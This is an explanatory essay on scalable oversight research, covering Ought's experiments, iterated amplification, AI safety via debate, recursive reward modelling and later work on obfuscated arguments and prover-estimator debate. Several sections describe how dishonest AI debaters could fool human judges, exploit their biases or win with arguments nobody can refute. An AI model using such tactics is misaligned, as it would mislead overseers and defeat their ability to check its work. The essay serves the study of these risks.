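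Shah also liked that iterated amplification can imitate a computation too long for anyone to carry out. He thought well-honed human intuition almost always beats short explicit reasoning, so a system that could imitate only short reasoning wouldn't be much use. He found it reasonable to view intuition itself as the product of iterated amplification. Like the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, this view makes the scheme more plausible as a way to gain ability but gives little reason to think it would be safe.

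### Judging arguments one step at a time

By 2019, Ought had switched from having participants divide up a task to having them divide up the job of judging someone else's work on it. Stuhlmüller explained that the original design corresponded to an agent that imitates the amplified overseer, and the new one to an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the overseer's judgements. He later said that developers would probably need reinforcement learning to keep up with other AI systems.

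Shah reported the change in #62, in August 2019, and wasn't sure how much it mattered for alignment. He thought it would help if reinforcement learning worked much better than imitation. But an agent trained to judge work doesn't do the work, so developers would have to train a second agent to do it or train one agent for both. The original design might be better if doing a task and judging it required different subquestions.

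Ought began with questions about Wikipedia articles that the experts could read and the judge couldn't. More than 60 participants were soon working over 150 hours a week on its experiments. For the study Ought (2020) published that January, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert backed the main claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

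Each participant then judged a single step. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the smaller claims were. No participant saw the review. At least four people judged each step, and a main claim passed only if every step passed.

Ought compared these two-level arguments (depth 2) with main claims backed directly by quotations (depth 1) and main claims with no evidence (depth 0). It collected 2,722 judgements. Without evidence, participants were guessing, and their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims.

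| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it was. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of about 51 per cent. Ought also chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while accepting few false ones. At depth 2, the best rule was close to letting the most sceptical judge decide. A step failed if that person gave it less than about a 23 per cent chance of being true. When Ought used the median judgement and a pass mark of 75 per cent instead, accuracy fell to 55 per cent. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes to the rule had large effects.

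The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for iterated amplification, because the method needs answers to keep improving as questions are split further. Ought couldn't tell whether the results at the two depths differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges had also read more text than the depth-1 judges, which should have helped them. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims to suit two-level arguments.

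The individual errors are more informative than the averages. In one argument, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer's words "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Other details made this clear, such as one character being a college graduate, but they were scattered through the review and the opposing expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation. In another argument, the false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film banned in China was spreading its political statement. He was glad the film was still reaching audiences, but because of its artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that the evidence for the political part was missing. Ought examined nine false claims that passed under one version of the rule and found missing evidence of this kind in eight of them.

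Shah summarised the study in #86, in February 2020, and described the two experts as an honest player and a malicious one. The same issue covered OpenAI's experiments on debate. Evans (2020) shared the results with alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and Wei Dai commented that they did "not seem very conclusive". Dai had found no sign of the further experiments Ought had talked about, and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this type.

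### Thinking that may not split

The main objection to factored cognition is that much hard thinking doesn't divide into pieces that make sense on their own. The film reviews were short, but their meaning still depended on details spread across the page. A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook would be much harder. A student reaches it after solving many easier problems and gradually forming the right concepts. A group of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that understanding into writing.

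Stuhlmüller raised the textbook problem in his talk and admitted that he didn't know exactly how to solve it. He answered generally that a tree of workspaces can carry out any algorithm, and that the tree is allowed to be extremely wasteful because a fast trained agent will eventually replace it. Participants also don't have to know right away how to split a question. They can first ask which approach to take, and use many subquestions to work that out.

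This reply addresses the extra work of splitting questions better than the difficulty of doing it. A tree of workspaces might run the right algorithm even though nobody working in short shifts could discover it. Stuhlmüller later acknowledged "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, most of which divide up one particular problem, such as a rough numerical estimate. To go far beyond what the overseer could do alone, people would have to specify general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought was harder to get right. Ought's results give a reason to doubt that context is a minor problem, but they don't settle the matter, because the arguments were only two levels deep and the experts couldn't explain their objections in their own words.

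### From volunteers to Elicit

Ought later returned to dividing up tasks, using language models instead of people. It built Elicit, a research assistant that helps users answer questions from the scientific literature. Elicit's developers split that job into smaller ones, such as finding relevant papers, answering a question from each abstract and combining the answers. Stuhlmüller saw this as the natural continuation of the experiments with people, and expected AI assistants to take over more of the splitting.

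He described the aim as supervising process instead of outcomes. Under outcome supervision, developers train a system end to end to produce good final results. Ought wanted to assemble a system from steps that people could understand, and to keep the wider context out of each step so that hidden reasoning couldn't determine the answer. When its tools checked whether a medical trial used a placebo, for example, they recorded the input and output of every step so that a developer could find the one that went wrong.

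Stuhlmüller thought this might be a safer way to build powerful AI, but only if it could match the results of end-to-end training. It also had to be accurate, and at one stage Ought had cut its models' rate of misrepresenting sources only to about 10 per cent, which he called "obviously still unacceptable". His proposed remedies included splitting up the work of checking each claim and having models criticise their own answers in a form of debate.

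## Debate and recursive reward modelling

Debate is a training method built around a contest like the one between Ought's experts. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue about a question while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. Like iterated amplification, debate aims to let a person supervise an agent more capable than they are. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an alignment technique should create an overseer who knows everything the model knows.

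### How a debate works

Both agents see the question and state their answers, which may be the same because nobody assigns them sides. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge picks a winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so developers can train them by self-play, as DeepMind did with its Go programs. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answers. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

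Irving and colleagues gave the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it doesn't expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali after the opening answers, since it sounds warmer, and then of Alaska after Alice's objection.

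The possible statements and replies form a tree, and each debate follows one path through it. The judge reads only that path, but strong opponents would each have chosen their best line of argument, so the result is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can get some idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. This is why Alice should lose if she answers the case for Bali by saying "Wait, no...Hawaii!", though the rule would seem odd in an ordinary conversation. Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

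### From NP to PSPACE

To estimate how far a judge could get with this help, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a program that never makes a mistake but must work quickly, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one agent offers an answer with evidence and the program checks it, together they can handle the class NP, which consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. One example is whether a large sudoku has a solution, since a completed grid can be checked quickly.

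Debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains all of NP, and computer scientists believe it is larger. It includes the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

Debate can settle more questions than a single agent can because it adds an opponent. With a single agent, the program accepts a claim if there is some evidence *x* that passes its check. In a debate with one reply, Alice needs an *x* that passes the check whatever reply *y* Bob chooses, written ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), where H is the judge and *q* the question. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow up to a fixed power of the question's length, debates can settle every question in PSPACE.

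Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a lie about a long calculation. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false. If she says four for 1 to 8 and three for 9 to 16, her opponent, Bob, picks the upper half, which has only two. Alice splits that half, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. After four splits she is left claiming, say, that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to check that one number. About 30 splits would be enough for a range of a billion.

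Bob can always find the false half because the theorem assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Human judges may also refuse to give up a false belief, or fail to follow a dispute about mathematics they have never studied.

### Digits, cats and dogs

The experiment in the debate paper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels and could not lie about a pixel's value. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels before the debates. The agents chose which pixels to reveal by searching through possible games.

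| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues emphasised the results in the last column, because an agent in a real debate also states its answer at the start. That rule makes the judge's task easier, because the judge compares two digits instead of ten, although the liar won if any of the nine false digits would have fooled the judge. When the liar could change its lie, the judge still chose among all ten digits, so the smaller gains of 11.5 and 15 percentage points are a fairer measure of what debate added. Many of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest agent couldn't reveal the blank areas where an 8 would have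 had ink.

OpenAI announced *AI safety via debate* on 3 May 2018, along with a website where people could play a similar game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The players can describe the photograph and draw rectangles on it, and each may reveal one pixel. An honest player might say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. If the liar says the green is a blade of grass, the honest player can reply that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows until a single pixel can settle it. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie.

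Shah covered the paper in issue #5, which GreaterWrong lists under 7 May 2018. A week later, in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, Shah (2018) highlighted a post on debate by the forum writer Vaniver, who had played several games on the website. Vaniver came away more optimistic about debate but worried that it worked only because the examples were so simple. Shah, who hadn't played, admitted that he had at first found it quite unintuitive that a debate picks out one path in a tree of arguments, and thought concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped.

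### Are people good enough judges?

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that machine learning alone could not answer this question. They suspected that debate has a threshold. A judge who is open to correction could reach conclusions they would never have found alone, but a judge with a strong bias might reward agents for exploiting it. Groups of judges can have a similar threshold. If 11 people decide independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time when each person is right 60 per cent of the time, but only about 25 per cent of the time when each is right 40 per cent of the time.

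AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. Experimenters would choose questions with known answers, hide some of the relevant information from the judge, and find out whether honesty was the winning strategy. This last step is difficult, since honest players might win only because the liars are inexperienced or need longer to invent a lie. In the cat-and-dog game, for example, a judge could ruin the test by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible.

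They had already seen how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and chose the liar. The honest expert never learned what the judge was thinking, so couldn't correct the mistake. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. They also hoped to find or train unusually good judges, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals.

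Alignment Newsletter #47 highlighted this work, but Richard Ngo wrote the entry and Shah gave no opinion. Ngo found the proposal very sensible and thought it applied to any safety method that depends on human feedback. He had some doubts about how much debates between people could reveal about debaters far more capable than any person.

### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind proposed another way to help human judges. In ordinary reward modelling, people evaluate the results of an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their evaluations, and the agent learns to get high scores from that model. The agent can find solutions nobody would have thought of, as long as people can recognise a good result.

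Sometimes people can't evaluate an agent's work, or doing so would take too long. The example in Alignment Newsletter #34 is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a great deal of time, so developers would first use reward modelling to train simpler helper agents that summarise plots or assess the prose and the characters. A person would rely on their reports to rate the novels. If a helper's own task is hard to evaluate, developers can train further helpers for that task, which makes the method recursive.

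Shah compared iterated amplification with the alternatives by picturing a tree in which each argument rests on smaller considerations. Iterated amplification learns how to split up and recombine the arguments, while in debate a person evaluates one path. Recursive reward modelling seemed less recursive to him, because evaluating a result, such as by checking a novel's plot, is usually a different kind of task from producing it, rather than a smaller version of the same task.

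Shah also thought the method needed tasks that finish quickly. If an agent teaches mathematics to children, days or months may pass before there is any result to evaluate. Approval-directed training has less trouble with this, because the overseer can rate each lesson plan without waiting to see how the children do. For these reasons he was "a bit less optimistic" about recursive reward modelling, though he looked forward to work that would prove him wrong.

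Leike's approach separates what the agent should do, which the reward model specifies, from how the agent does it. Shah agreed that this might make the goal easier to inspect and reduce the amount of human feedback needed, but he considered most of the advantages speculative. He wrote that people find reward functions unintuitive and that, if agents could understand ordinary language, he would probably not want developers to turn instructions into a reward for the agent to maximise.

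Shah returned to the subject at the start of 2020, when he summarised a podcast interview with Leike in Alignment Newsletter #79. Leike wanted a method that worked for agents that act, for example by writing emails, as well as systems that answer questions. He warned that errors may compound through the recursion, because small errors in the lowest reward models produce slightly worse helpers, which lead to worse evaluations one level up.

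By then Shah had become more optimistic. He attributed this mainly to seeing more value in methods for training AI systems to do specific tasks, as opposed to methods that try to work out human values in general. He had already recognised in 2018 that recursive reward modelling was aimed at specific tasks, so the change was in how much he valued that. He didn't return to his objection about slow tasks.

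### Reliance on explicit reasoning

In an interview that he summarised in Alignment Newsletter #38, Shah said that iterated amplification and debate both depend on explicit human reasoning rather than intuition. Both use an exponentially large tree of deliberation, and if the person at each point has a good quality, such as careful judgement about evidence, the whole tree should have it too. He had recently argued that good intuition almost always beats short explicit reasoning, so the methods need very large trees to compete.

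Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* argues that adversarial training creates a need for methods like amplification and debate. If developers use it to keep an agent corrigible, the adversary should be more capable than the agent, so people need a way to supervise the adversary. Shah presented amplification and debate as ways to approximate the answer a huge tree of people would reach. He wrote that it was controversial to assume such a tree could do any task we care about. If the tree also knew everything the agent knew, he wrote, the argument for safety could become significantly stronger.

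Even perfect judgements would not solve the problem of inner optimizers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assessed amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling separately on outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). Hubinger also considered whether each method could compete with less safe ones on training cost and performance. He wrote that earlier work had mostly considered proposals one at a time or concentrated on outer alignment.

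### Arguments nobody can refute

OpenAI later ran experiments with human debaters, using physics puzzles with clear answers that most people get wrong. In the early debates, dishonest players could often evade their opponents' arguments by calling a question ambiguous or changing the subject. The researchers added cross-examination, in which a player questions a stand-in for the opponent. The stand-in knows only the earlier part of the debate, so a dishonest player could no longer choose a convenient definition after hearing the objection to it.

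Shah summarised this work in #86 and enjoyed it a lot. The concrete examples made him more optimistic about debate, because the results seemed to be getting closer to the theoretical ideal. But he also described a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve. A dishonest player can build an argument so complicated that neither side understands it well, and the honest player may not know how to refute it.

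Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither agent can tell which. The honest agent may be certain the conclusion is wrong, yet each step looks 99 per cent likely to be true. If it has to attack one step, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. The prime-counting game avoids this problem only because Bob can work out the true count for each half. A real agent often couldn't, so a dishonest opponent could win without being more capable than the honest agent.

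*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton et al., 2025), which Irving co-wrote, sets out what developers would need in order to rely on debate. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Besides debate, outer alignment would require good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible strategies. Without those guarantees, an agent that never tried its best arguments during training could settle into play that looks honest only because no opponent has tested it properly.

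A month later, in June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution, prover-estimator debate. One agent, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the whole argument without finding the false step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, an honest agent can win without much more computation than its opponent. The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the answer. The 100-step argument fails this condition. If its steps are independent, raising the probability of each from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the probability of the conclusion from about 37 to about 90 per cent.

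Tests with realistic judges have given debate some support. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes experiments in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story the judge hadn't read, and could show the judge verified quotations. The experiments compared debate with "consultancy", where the judge hears from a single adviser who has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Julian Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy.

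Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, helped run a larger test in 2024 with language models as both debaters and judges. Debate again did better than consultancy when the consultant's side was chosen at random. It also did better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed on tasks without hidden information. The mixed results matter for the original aim because a person supervising a more capable AI system may have the same information as the system and still fail to follow its reasoning.

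In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a technical plan for AI safety with Shah as its lead author. The plan uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods, including debate, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems' work. The goal is for people to judge an output about as well as they would if they understood all of the system's reasons for producing it. The plan also includes monitoring and access controls to limit the harm a misaligned model could do if training fails.
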